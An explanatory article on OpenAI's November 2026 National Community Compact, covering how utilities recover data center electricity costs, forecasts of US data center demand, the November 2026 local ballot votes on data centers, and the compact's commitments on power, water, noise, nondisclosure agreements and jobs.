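# OpenAI's National Community Compact and who pays for data center electricity

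## How do data centers get their electricity, and who normally pays?

On November 5, 2026, OpenAI published a National Community Compact, a list of promises to the American communities where it builds large data centers, which it now calls "compute campuses". The company promised to pay for all of the electricity, and the infrastructure that supplies it, at future US campuses that it both owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*. It also proposed rules to protect residents near any company's data centers. Whether the pledge affects other customers depends on how the cost of power plants and lines reaches household bills.

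### Watts and watt-hours

Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity, and energy is the amount used over time. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. A site that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh), or 1,000 kilowatt-hours, the unit on household bills. National totals are usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), each a million megawatt-hours.

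The average American home used 10,457 kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA). That is an average draw of about 1.2 kilowatts. A data center running at one gigawatt around the clock therefore uses as much electricity as roughly 840,000 homes.

Few data centers run at their full rating around the clock. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) put average use at around half of the grid connection, mostly because operators keep spare equipment and take machines down for maintenance. They add that this figure is poorly documented. If it is right, a data center with a one-gigawatt connection uses about as much electricity in a year as 420,000 homes, although the utility still has to be ready to deliver the whole gigawatt. The comparison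 applies to yearly energy use, not peak demand. Homes use more electricity on hot afternoons and cold mornings, so 840,000 homes, which average about one gigawatt over the year, need considerably more power plant capacity than that at the hour of highest demand.

### From the power plant to the bill

Power plants send electricity out at high voltage because less of it is then lost as heat along the way. According to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), transmission lines carry the power to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and distribution lines then take it to the end user. A data center that draws hundreds of megawatts usually bypasses the distribution lines and connects to the transmission system through its own substation. That substation serves only the data center, but the new power plants and reinforced lines farther back in the network may serve everybody,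 and most of the arguments about who should pay concern this shared equipment.

In much of the country, electricity comes from a vertically integrated utility, which Resources for the Future's *Electricity 101* defines as a company that owns the power plants as well as the transmission and distribution lines in its area. The utility has a monopoly, and in exchange it accepts supervision by a state utility commission, which approves what it may charge. CallMePower's *What is the Electricity Grid?* explains that the utility also needs the commission's approval to build a power plant.

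The commission sets prices in a proceeding called a rate case. It starts by working out how much money the utility needs to collect in a year, a sum known as the revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed rate of return)

The rate base is what the utility has invested in plants, lines and other equipment, less the depreciation that customers have already paid for. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a power plant with a 40-year life, and the commission allows a return of 7%. In the first year customers owe $25 million in depreciation and about $70 million in return, before fuel, wages or taxes. The return shrinks as the plant ages, but customers keep paying for it for 40 years. The commission then divides the revenue requirement among groups of customers, such as households and factories, in a step called cost allocation. Finally,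 it approves rates that should bring in each group's share.

Because so much of the total is fixed, a big new customer can raise or lower everyone else's rates. A utility with fixed costs of $2 billion a year and annual sales of 20 TWh would need a flat charge of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to recover those costs. If a new data center buys another 5 TWh a year and the utility can serve it with existing plants and lines, the same $2 billion is spread over 25 TWh and the charge falls to 8 cents. If the utility must instead add $1 billion a year in fixed costs, and everyone pays the same rate, the charge rises to 12 cents. Real rates are more complicated, but developers who argue that their projects help other customers are relying on the first case, and opponents fear the second.

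### Competitive markets and capacity auctions

Other states, including Texas and Ohio, have separated power generation from local delivery. Independent companies own the power plants and sell their output in a wholesale market. The local utility keeps the wires, and the commission still approves what it charges for using them. National Grid's *Where does electricity come from?* distinguishes two charges on customers' bills, a supply charge for the electricity itself and a delivery charge for the equipment that brings it.

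The two systems overlap. Some utilities generate everything they sell, while others buy from independent producers or from a regional wholesale market, according to an EIA passage quoted in the University of Washington's *Brief on Electricity Infrastructure*. Wisconsin's utilities, for instance, own power plants under commission supervision and also trade in a regional market.

Competition shifts some of the risk from customers to investors. When an independent company builds a plant that turns out to be unnecessary, its investors take the loss, because no commission has promised them a return. But customers can still face higher prices. In a wholesale market, the most expensive plant needed in a given hour generally sets the price for all the electricity sold in that hour, so extra demand from one buyer can raise the price for every buyer.

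Several regions also run a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available at times of highest demand, whether or not they end up running much. The grid operator forecasts the peak for a future year, adds a safety margin, and takes offers from plant owners, cheapest first, until it has enough. The last offer it takes sets the price for all of them. Electricity suppliers cover the cost in proportion to their customers' share of the peak and pass it on in the supply charge. (Texas has no such auction. It relies on very high energy prices during shortages to reward plants for being there.)

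Prices in these auctions can change sharply. Data center demand in Virginia contributed to an 833% increase in the regional capacity price, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*. The capacity price is only one part of a customer's bill, and "contributed to" doesn't specify how much of the increase data centers caused. Still, the effect matters for any promise by a data center to pay its own way, because its demand can raise its neighbors' capacity charges even if it pays its own in full.

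### Why one very large customer is different

American electricity demand was nearly flat for 15 years, then grew by an average of 2.1% a year over the next five, according to a Utility Dive report on an EIA outlook. Growth from houses and shops comes in thousands of small pieces. Some developments run late and others fill up early, so forecasting errors roughly cancel, and a utility can add equipment as the need becomes clear.

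A single one-gigawatt campus can draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. A developer can often put up the buildings in two or three years, while a major transmission line may take a decade, so the campus can be ready before the equipment to serve it. If a utility builds for a campus that later shrinks or never opens, the plant and the lines remain in the rate base, and the commission has to decide whether other customers or the utility's shareholders pay for them. For this reason, utilities increasingly ask large customers for financial assurance, which is money or guarantees put up in advance.

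The strain is also local, which national averages don't show. By 2030, data centers could use more than 20% of the electricity in seven more states, including Oregon, Iowa and Arizona, according to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members are mostly utilities.

### How much electricity US data centers use

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their central projection for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%. They count the servers and AI chips that manufacturers have shipped or expect to ship, multiply by the average power draw of each type, and add cooling and other overheads. When they raised two assumptions about the servers that answer users' requests (idle power and the share of computing capacity in use) from 20% to 30% each, the 2030 total rose by a fifth. Setting all the uncertain assumptions to give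 either low or high electricity use produces a range of 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity.

EPRI reached a similar estimate in February 2026 using a different method. It estimated how many of the data centers that developers were building or planning would be running by 2030. EPRI calculates that data centers will use 9% of US electricity if most of the projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning open on time. The share rises to 17% if all the projects in both groups open, along with 30% of those in early planning.

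The agreement between the two is somewhat reassuring, but both rely on the industry's own plans, and the Berkeley model does not account for a shortage of grid power. The International Energy Agency expects much less growth. In *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, it projects that total US electricity use will rise by more than 420 TWh over five years. Smith and colleagues project that data centers alone will add 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030, and the forecast they use for the rest of the economy implies another 926 TWh. Their projection covers one more year, but that does not explain such a large gap.

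Forecasts in gigawatts are even harder to compare, because "capacity" can mean the computing equipment a building is designed to hold or the size of the grid connection its owner has requested. If data centers used 50% of their connection capacity on average, Smith and colleagues' 649 TWh would require 148 GW of connections by 2030, or about 17 GW of additions every year. In July 2026, the research firm BloombergNEF projected 194 GW of data center demand in 2035, a fifth of US power, as James (2026) reported in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. Seven months earlier, its projection for the same year was 106 GW. An 83% increase in seven months makes the forecast a weak basis for deciding whether to build a power plant meant to last 40 years. Not all revisions have been upward. The Berkeley researchers' estimate for 2024 was at the low end of the range they had published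 before.

US electricity demand grew by 2% in 2025, more than three times the average rate of the previous decade, and data centers accounted for around half of the increase, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

### OpenAI's building programme

OpenAI's part in this expansion is called Stargate, a $500 billion venture announced in January 2025 with the cloud computing company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The partners planned to spend $100 billion at first and the full sum over four years, according to IntuitionLabs' *OpenAI Stargate*, and by February 2026 OpenAI described more than $400 billion as already "in play".

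The accompanying target was 10 GW of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. On April 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed that target, having added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. The milestone refers to capacity under contract, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), which also reported that Stargate had changed from a specific venture into a catchall brand for all of the company's data center plans. The computing capacity OpenAI could use was far smaller, at an estimated 1.9 GW in 2025, up from about 0.2 GW in 2023, according to company figures in Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026). Most of the electricity demand that Stargate implies is therefore still to come, and many decisions about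 who will pay to meet it have yet to be made.

OpenAI will own some of these sites and rent space at others. In Georgia it is spending $30 billion on its own 3.2 GW campus (Collins 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*). In Ohio it has signed a 20-year lease at an 8 GW campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer, will build, own and operate, with the first 800 MW due in 2028 (Channel Insider, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing*). Oracle supplies a large share of the rest under an agreement worth more than $300 billion over five years (Converge Digest, *OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank Unveil 5 New Stargate AI Data Center Sites*).

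Who owns a data center affects who deals with the utility. According to OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (January 2026), OpenAI's development partners at the Wisconsin site are underwriting the power infrastructure through a special rate from the local utility, WEC Energy Group. In Michigan, Oracle and the developer Related Digital are working with DTE Energy, which will supply the campus from existing plants and a new battery that the project pays for. At a campus in Milam County, Texas, SB Energy plans to build most of the power supply itself.

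## What did voters decide about data centers in November 2026?

State utility commissions have the main say over what a data center pays toward the grid, but towns and counties usually decide whether a developer can build one, because they control zoning and permits. On November 3, 2026, two days before OpenAI published its compact, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot contests on data centers and favored limits in 40, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), published by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* tracked 45 measures, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*. In both counts, the town of Harwood, North Dakota, was the only place where voters did not favor limits.

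The 40 results include 27 restrictive measures that voters approved and 13 pro-development measures that they defeated. Bonatesta sorts them as follows.

| Measure | Contests | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large data centers only | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium (a temporary halt) | 3 | Maine | Approved |
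| New zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantee from developers | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Advisory vote in support of data centers | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 | Defeated |
| Rezoning of land for data centers | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | Defeated |
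| Data centers as a permitted use of a site | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada | Defeated |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Defeated |
| Extra review of large projects | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Defeated |

Nine of the 41 votes were advisory, and several of the binding measures let developers build if they meet conditions. Mahoney (2026) therefore overstated the results in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* by writing that voters everywhere except Harwood had either banned data centers or halted all planned ones.

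The contests were also concentrated in a few places, with 21 of the 41 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. They did not represent 41 separate projects. Wilmington's four rezoning questions all came from one dispute, in which residents petitioned in March to overturn the rezoning of four parcels for a proposed $6 billion data center, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. If Wilmington is counted once, the national tally is 37 out of 38, which is almost as lopsided.

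### Three Ohio measures

Issue 28 in Grove City, a suburb of Columbus, requires a citywide vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts, or use more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Twenty megawatts is the average draw of about 17,000 homes, and a one-gigawatt campus would draw 50 times as much. The measure also sets enforceable standards for a development's effects on the community.

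Grove City voters approved Issue 28, an amendment that requires public votes on developments above certain thresholds, as Geniusz (2026) reported in *Grove City approves Issue 28 to force votes on developments*. The local dispute concerned a site where a company called Headwaters wants to put at least six warehouses of servers. Opponents argued that the amendment could also hold back growth unrelated to data centers, according to Geniusz's *Grove City's Issue 28 seeks to prevent development* (2026). The thresholds do apply to developments in general, so a 60-acre business park could need a vote too. But a developer that wins over residents can still build in Grove City, which gives companies a practical reason to make promises before a vote.

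Perry's Issue 16 is milder still. It requires developers of hyperscale (very large) data centers who want certain tax incentives from the village to take out a bond backing the local tax revenue they promise. The village can claim against the bond if the money doesn't arrive. More than 87% of voters supported the measure, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. The bond resembles the financial assurance that utilities ask of large customers, but it protects the village budget. It doesn't protect electricity customers if a utility builds a power plant for a data center that never opens.

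Piqua's voters went much further and banned data centers within city limits by a margin of two to one. The Highland County Press reports that on the same day they recalled three commissioners, including the mayor and vice-mayor, who had approved a data center for Meta in November 2025.

### How many of Ohio's bans were outright?

Press accounts disagree about the number of data center bans in Ohio. Bonatesta counts 11, three full and eight partial. *Ohio voters reject large data centers in all 10 communities with bans* (The Blade, 2026) gives a total of ten in its headline. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, names nine: outright bans in Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua, and bans on data centers using more than 25 megawatts in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury.

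Much of the confusion probably comes from the measures' titles, which suggest outright bans. The attorney general certified a state constitutional amendment proposed by a group called Conserve Ohio under the title "Prohibition of Construction of a Data Center", but the text prohibits only data centers with a total power demand above 25 megawatts. Sunbury's charter amendment has the same title, according to the local news site 1808Delaware, but Trapnell correctly lists it as a 25-megawatt ban.

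The Highland County Press reports that nine communities passed initiatives modeled on the statewide proposal. If that is right, only two of Ohio's 11 bans remain, so Trapnell's figure of five outright bans is too high. Bonatesta's figure of three is close, and would be exactly right if one of the nine communities dropped the proposal's threshold. Ohio voters probably passed two or three complete bans, including Piqua's, and eight or nine bans on large data centers.

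The difference between a 25-megawatt limit and a complete ban hardly matters to companies such as OpenAI. The limit would prevent most modern data centers, according to Henry's *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers*. The first phase of the Ohio campus where OpenAI has signed a lease is 800 megawatts, 32 times the limit. The difference matters more to a hospital or local business that wants a modest server building, which the limit permits but a complete ban may not.

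### Why Harwood's voters went the other way

Voters in Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than 1,000 residents about ten miles from Fargo, rejected an amendment to the town charter by 325 to 105. The amendment would have required an independent review of technical information, at least one public hearing and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence before the city could approve a large industrial project (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

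The proposal grew out of a dispute over a data center that the Texas company Applied Digital is building there, with Oracle as the expected user. The mayors of Harwood and Fargo signed nondisclosure agreements with the company in July 2025. The public heard about the project in August, and the city council approved it in September. Rogelberg quotes Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the amendment, as saying residents had about three weeks' notice before construction began. Applied Digital responds that it holds town halls and one-on-one meetings well beyond what the law requires.

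The ballot question doesn't support Newsweek and Fortune's description of the result as a vote in favor of data centers, because the amendment would not have touched Applied Digital's existing project and covered other large developments as well. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed it because, he said, a city of Harwood's size could not afford the reviews. He and the regional chamber of commerce campaigned against it, and the chamber and a group of residents paid for mailers, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Swartz complained that the rewritten ballot summary made the proposal sound so burdensome that an uninformed voter would naturally reject it. Matt Gardner, who directs the North Dakota League of Cities, considers the vote an example of local decision-making working as it should.

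A three-to-one defeat is clear, even allowing for the campaign. It suggests that some voters who might have wanted a say over data centers didn't want new procedures for every large business.

### Candidates who ran against data centers

In Ohio's US Senate race, Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Republican senator Jon Husted after making data centers central to the campaign. Brown called Husted "the face of data centers", Trapnell reports. Opposition to data centers had by then led President Trump to speak up for the industry. It had also "transformed the midterm election landscape", according to Levy (2026) in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*.

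It is hard to say how much the issue helped Brown. Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats nationwide that day and took a majority of legislative chambers for the first time since before the 2010 elections, Bonatesta reports. A Democrat running in Ohio would have benefited from that swing regardless of data centers, and Trump's support for the industry makes it harder to separate a vote against data centers from a vote against the president's party. The Piqua recall is better evidence because voters there removed particular officials over a particular approval.

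Ohio's next governor will inherit two decisions that affect data center costs. The state suspended a sales and use tax break for new data center construction in May, and the outgoing governor, Mike DeWine, said in August that the suspension would last until the end of his term, according to WYSU's *DeWine* (2026). Legislators also left for their summer recess without passing a bill that would have created a separate electric rate class for data centers and capped local tax abatements at 50%. A separate rate class would make it easier for the utility commission to assign data centers the costs of serving them, which none of the local measures could do.

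### What has happened since

Soon after its side won in Ohio, Conserve Ohio called on state lawmakers to pass a 12-month moratorium on all data center development before the end of the year. The group also wants its constitutional amendment, which missed the 2026 election, on the ballot in 2027.

Ohio requires signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor to put a constitutional amendment on the ballot. The 2026 attempt needed 413,487 valid signatures. Record turnout in November has raised the number required, a difficulty Kasler (2026) described in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*.

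The day after the election, the select board in Hollis, Maine, tightened a proposed moratorium on data centers. The draft had covered those with at least 25,000 square feet of data center area, and the board lowered the threshold to 2,500. Residents will vote on the 180-day moratorium on December 8, according to McCauley (2026) in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.

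In Clarksville, Arkansas, by contrast, voters on December 1 approved up to $55 billion in industrial revenue bonds for a data center that Serverfarm is already building, as Platt (2026) reported in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. The city council had passed two ordinances in July, one for up to $50 billion for equipment and improvements and the other for up to $5 billion for land. Residents gathered 425 signatures on each to force a vote. In such deals, a city typically issues the bonds and leases the property to the company, whose lease payments repay the investors. City ownership usually removes the property from the ordinary tax rolls, so the ordinances also authorize the company to make an agreed payment in place of taxes.

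Clarksville voters approved the bonds. Rejecting them would have made the project harder to finance but would not in itself have stopped construction. Before Clarksville, limits on data centers had won 46 of the year's 47 local contests, including six held before November. Counting Clarksville's two measures, limits have won 46 of 49.

On December 15, Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on a measure to prohibit any data center, or group of data centers, that needs 25 megawatts or more in total. More than 700 residents signed a petition for the special election after Stark Power proposed a $3.4 billion data center, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026). Unlike Serverfarm, Stark Power has not begun construction and still needs the city's approval, so a yes vote could stop the project.

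Harwood and Clarksville, the only two places where voters sided with developers, each had a data center under construction that the vote could not directly stop. Voters there may have seen less point in restrictions as a result. But Piqua's council had also approved its data center a year before the vote, and residents there responded with a ban and a recall.

### Do the results reflect public opinion?

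The places that voted were not a random sample. Mahoney found that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. An initiative usually needs a project that alarms residents and enough organization to collect signatures, though the number of signatures can be small. In Trenton, Ohio, which has about 8,200 registered voters, a petition with 336 valid signatures led to a vote. The city council declined to certify it, but the state's highest court ordered the city to hold the vote, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*.

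Other communities never held a vote, including three described by Ballotpedia. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected only about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. In Mason, Michigan, petitioners complained that the city's data center ordinance was too weak, and the council repealed it rather than defend it at the polls. Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums before election day, according to the headline of Rogelberg's *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026). The ballot contests therefore leave out both places where opposition was too weak to force a vote and places where it had already won.

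Some voters reject any ballot question they find confusing. This could have helped defeat the 13 pro-development measures that failed, and perhaps contributed to the result in Harwood. It can't explain why 27 restrictive measures passed, because those needed a majority to vote yes.

Across all the contests, 77% of voters went against data centers, according to Mahoney, who wrote the day after the election, before counting had finished. Polls suggest that opposition is nearly as common among people who had no local measure to vote on. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction. Power Clean Future Ohio's *Ohio Communities Rebuke Data Centers on Election Day* reports that 70% of Americans oppose data centers in their own communities. That figure deserves less weight, because the group campaigns on energy policy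 and attributes the number only to "reporting".

These percentages measure different things. Someone can support a pause while the state writes better rules and still oppose a permanent ban, and a person who dislikes data centers in general may accept one that pays for a new high school. The Ohio poll makes it unlikely that November's results came only from a few unusually hostile towns, but it doesn't measure how voters in an average town would respond to a specific project with specific benefits.

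The Ohio results are consistent with conditions on data centers being more popular than bans, though a handful of towns with different projects and different politics can't establish a pattern. Perry's financial guarantee, the least restrictive of the Ohio measures described above, won more than 87% of the vote. Roughly 80% of Wilmington's voters rejected the rezonings, and about two thirds of Piqua's supported a complete ban. Earlier in the year, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where OpenAI's partners are building a Stargate campus, decided by 2,710 to 1,371 that the city must get their approval before creating large tax incremental districts, where growth in property tax revenue pays for roads, pipes and other costs of development.

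### What voters objected to

Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of these voters for their reasons, so most of the evidence comes from organizers and local reporting. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers "almost every time". Davis was talking to people the group hoped would vote, and the account doesn't show how many of them blamed data centers for their bills.

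Elsewhere the complaints were more varied. Residents of Harwood raised noise, water, air quality, traffic, electricity bills and the loss of small-town character. Swartz was particularly worried about noise because an elementary school is within about a mile of the site. Near Upper Sandusky, Ohio, the farmer and campaigner Angela Huffman was first concerned about farmland. Smartland Energy then proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant there that would sell its power to a data center on the neighboring 100 acres. Smartland said it would not build, own or run the data center.

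Secrecy and haste come up repeatedly, as in Harwood's nondisclosure agreements. In Ashville, the village council declared an emergency when it approved terms for talks with the developer EdgeConneX about two data centers and a gas power plant, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections*. Most of the terms were not legally binding. One of the few binding terms required EdgeConneX to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for the village's professional advisors. Residents still went to court for the right to vote on the terms, then voted them down.

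None of the 41 measures dealt with electricity rates. In most places the state utility commission sets those rates, so the lack of such measures doesn't show that voters were indifferent to their bills. Residents who wanted data centers to pay more for the grid could vote to block one, delay one or require a local vote on the next, but they could not vote on November 3 to divide the costs differently.

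## What does the National Community Compact promise?

The commitments in OpenAI's compact start with electricity costs, which none of the November ballot measures dealt with. The others concern water, noise, secrecy, jobs and the company's dealings with residents. OpenAI announced them in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) reproduces them word for word.

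The national compact is a template. OpenAI says each covered campus will have a local compact that adds local priorities to a common set of commitments.

### Which campuses it covers

The promises apply to every "future compute campus OpenAI owns and operates", so they don't cover a campus that a partner owns, even if OpenAI is its only user. Oracle and other partners build and own much of the infrastructure reserved for OpenAI's use, according to Seetharaman (2026) in *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centers*. Read literally, the wording also excludes a campus that OpenAI owns but pays another company to run.

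It is less clear whether "future" includes a campus already in planning, because the announcement gives no cut-off, such as the date of a permit or a power contract.

OpenAI has a practical reason for the limit. At a leased campus, the developer may hold the permits and the utility contract, and OpenAI can't make promises about those on its own. But it could make the same commitments a condition of the lease, and a tenant that signs a 20-year lease has some bargaining power. For everyone else's data centers, OpenAI relies on the blueprint's request that governments write similar rules.

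OpenAI's publicity can obscure this distinction. While presenting the new policies to reporters, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, pointed to a facility in southern Ohio that should create 2,500 long-term jobs. The facility appears to be the campus that SB Energy will own and operate. The national compact would not apply there, but OpenAI has promised a separate one.

### Paying for electricity and for cancelled projects

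OpenAI says it will pay the full cost of its electricity and of "the infrastructure needed to serve us". That clearly covers a substation built only for the campus, but it is less clear for a transmission line that a utility reinforces for several customers, because someone has to decide how much of the reinforcement the campus needed.

OpenAI also promises to provide financial assurances before "major spending begins", to protect other customers if it delays, shrinks or cancels a project. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on equipment for a campus that OpenAI then cancels. If OpenAI has guaranteed the whole sum, the utility can recover it. If the guarantee is for $100 million, the utility commission has to decide whether customers or shareholders bear the other $200 million.

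The announcement gives neither the amount of the assurance nor its form, which could be cash, a bank's letter of credit or OpenAI's own guarantee. The form matters because OpenAI is most likely to cancel a campus when it is short of money, which is also when its own guarantee would be worth least.

Each local compact also needs to specify whose "major spending" counts and how long the protection lasts. If the term means the utility's spending, the money will be in place before other customers have anything at risk, but if it means OpenAI's, the utility may already have ordered transformers by then. A campus that closes after ten years could leave customers with 30 years of payments on a power plant, and it isn't clear that "delayed, reduced, or canceled" covers a project that opened on time and later shut.

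### Water, power use and noise

OpenAI will write a water plan for each campus and "prioritize" closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water, or other systems that need little water. Because the company only promises to prioritize these systems, it could still choose one that needs more water at a particular site.

The promise to publish water and electricity use for each site is firmer. Site figures would show a town the demands on its own supply, which a company-wide total would not. The usefulness of the electricity figures will depend on how detailed they are, because an annual total would not show how much power a campus drew at the hour of highest demand.

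Press accounts differ on when residents will see noise studies. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, writes that OpenAI will share construction plans and noise projections before construction of a facility begins. OpenAI says it will "publish construction plans and independent noise studies before operations begin and annually afterward". EconoTimes reports OpenAI's version.

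Those two dates can be several years apart. A noise study done before construction can only be a forecast, but residents can use it to ask for a different layout, quieter fans or a larger buffer. A study published a week before the machines start would satisfy OpenAI's wording, but the buildings would already be up. The yearly studies should then show how loud the campus actually is.

Taken literally, the same sentence would let OpenAI publish construction plans after construction. That can't be the intention, because OpenAI also promises to involve residents early enough for their input to shape the project. In Seetharaman's account, which is closer to that aim, OpenAI gives residents access to the construction plans and information about their potential effects on traffic, noise and lighting. A local compact could make the timing clear by setting a deadline, such as 60 days before the first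 zoning hearing.

### Nondisclosure agreements

Accounts of the promise on secrecy also differ. In the announcement, OpenAI says "we will not use non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) with public officials". In *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*, Sataua (2026) describes the compact itself as making a weaker promise, that OpenAI will not require officials to sign NDAs "as a condition of discussions or negotiations".

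Under the first version, a mayor could not sign a general nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI, while under the second, a mayor could sign one voluntarily, and a small town hoping to attract a multibillion-dollar project may not feel free to refuse. Seetharaman and Deutscher both report the first, stronger version. OpenAI itself also told the public this, so residents can reasonably hold the company to it, but a local compact should repeat it to avoid disputes over which text governs.

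Both versions allow "narrow protections" for legitimate security information, trade secrets, and "proprietary or competitively sensitive information". The last category may not be narrow. A developer negotiating for land could argue that its name, the site and the size of the project are competitively sensitive, since publicity might raise the price or alert a rival. Those are the facts residents most want to know. In Harwood, two mayors signed nondisclosure agreements before the public knew about the data center. A promise like OpenAI's would have helped there only if the exceptions did not cover the existence of the project.

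The commitment also applies only to public officials, so it doesn't rule out secrecy agreements with landowners or with privately owned utilities, which hold much of the information about power supply.

### Jobs, reports and a local contact

For each campus, OpenAI will publish the number of jobs it expects to create, work with unions and training providers to prepare residents for them, and report each year on hiring and apprenticeships. A town could then compare the annual figures with the forecast. The company also promises "sustained investments" in priorities that residents help to choose, but sets no minimum amount.

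OpenAI promises residents a local point of contact "throughout the life of the campus" and a public report each year on how it is doing. The company will apparently write that report itself, since the noise studies are the only documents the announcement describes as independent. In July, it had gone further in Georgia, saying it would publish annual independent audits for its campus there, according to Data Centre Magazine's *OpenAI*.

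Early involvement may be the most valuable of these commitments, given how little notice Harwood's residents had. OpenAI says it will give people a say "while plans can still change", but it doesn't offer them a veto. They may be able to influence the layout or the choice of local investments, whereas Grove City's voters can now refuse a large development.

### How it differs from the January plan

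Ten months earlier, OpenAI had published a similar set of promises called Stargate Community. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026) described it as a pledge not to drive up local residents' electricity prices, with methods that would vary by location. The table compares that plan with the commitments OpenAI announced in November.

| Subject | January 2026 | November 2026 | Change |
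|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Every Stargate site, including partners' | Future campuses OpenAI owns and operates | Narrower |
| Electricity | OpenAI pays its own way so that local prices don't rise | OpenAI pays the full cost of its electricity and infrastructure | Payment repeated, promise about prices missing |
| Delayed, smaller or cancelled projects | No commitment | Financial assurance before major spending | New |
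| Using less power when the grid is short | Work with utilities on ways to do it | Not among the common commitments | Dropped from the list |
| Water | Priority for closed-loop or low-water cooling | Same priority, plus a water plan and published use for each site | Repeated and extended |
| Noise | No commitment | Independent studies | New |
| Nondisclosure agreements | No commitment | None with public officials, with exceptions | New |
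| Jobs | OpenAI Academies and work with unions | Job forecasts, annual hiring reports, work with unions and training providers | Reporting new, academies not mentioned |
| Local document | A tailored plan for every Stargate site | A local compact for each covered campus | Repeated under a new name |
| Local contact and annual report | No commitment | Both | New |

In January, OpenAI committed to paying its own way "so that our operations don't increase your electricity prices". The November commitment covers only what OpenAI itself pays, not its effect on other customers' prices. The difference matters if a campus pays its whole bill but its demand raises capacity prices for its neighbors. OpenAI would then have broken the January promise but might have kept the November one.

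The compact is stronger than the January plan on paying for additional power plants and grid upgrades. The plan listed this as one of several approaches OpenAI might take, depending on the site, while the compact makes full payment a standard term at every campus it covers.

Deutscher reports that OpenAI's new commitments include reducing power use at busy times, but the list that Slashdot reproduces doesn't include this. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has agreed to such cuts at its Georgia campus, and the blueprint proposes easier grid connections for campuses that can make them. At other campuses, whether OpenAI makes these cuts would depend on the local compact or the utility contract.

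The November announcement does not withdraw the January plan, and EconoTimes describes the new commitments as extending it. If both stand, people who live near a partner's campus still have the broad promise about prices, but they lack the newer, more specific protections of financial assurance, noise studies and limits on secrecy. They may also have to rely on the partner's own promises. For example, OpenAI noted in January that Microsoft's community commitments apply to the campuses Microsoft builds for OpenAI.

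### Was it a response to the election?

OpenAI told reporters that it had been working on the policies since August, Seetharaman writes. *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact* (Moon, 2026) also reports the company's claim that work on the pledges began before the vote. But on the day of the announcement, Lehane presented the pledges as a response to the vote. "Voters made their concerns about data centers clear in this week's elections," he wrote on LinkedIn, adding that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action".

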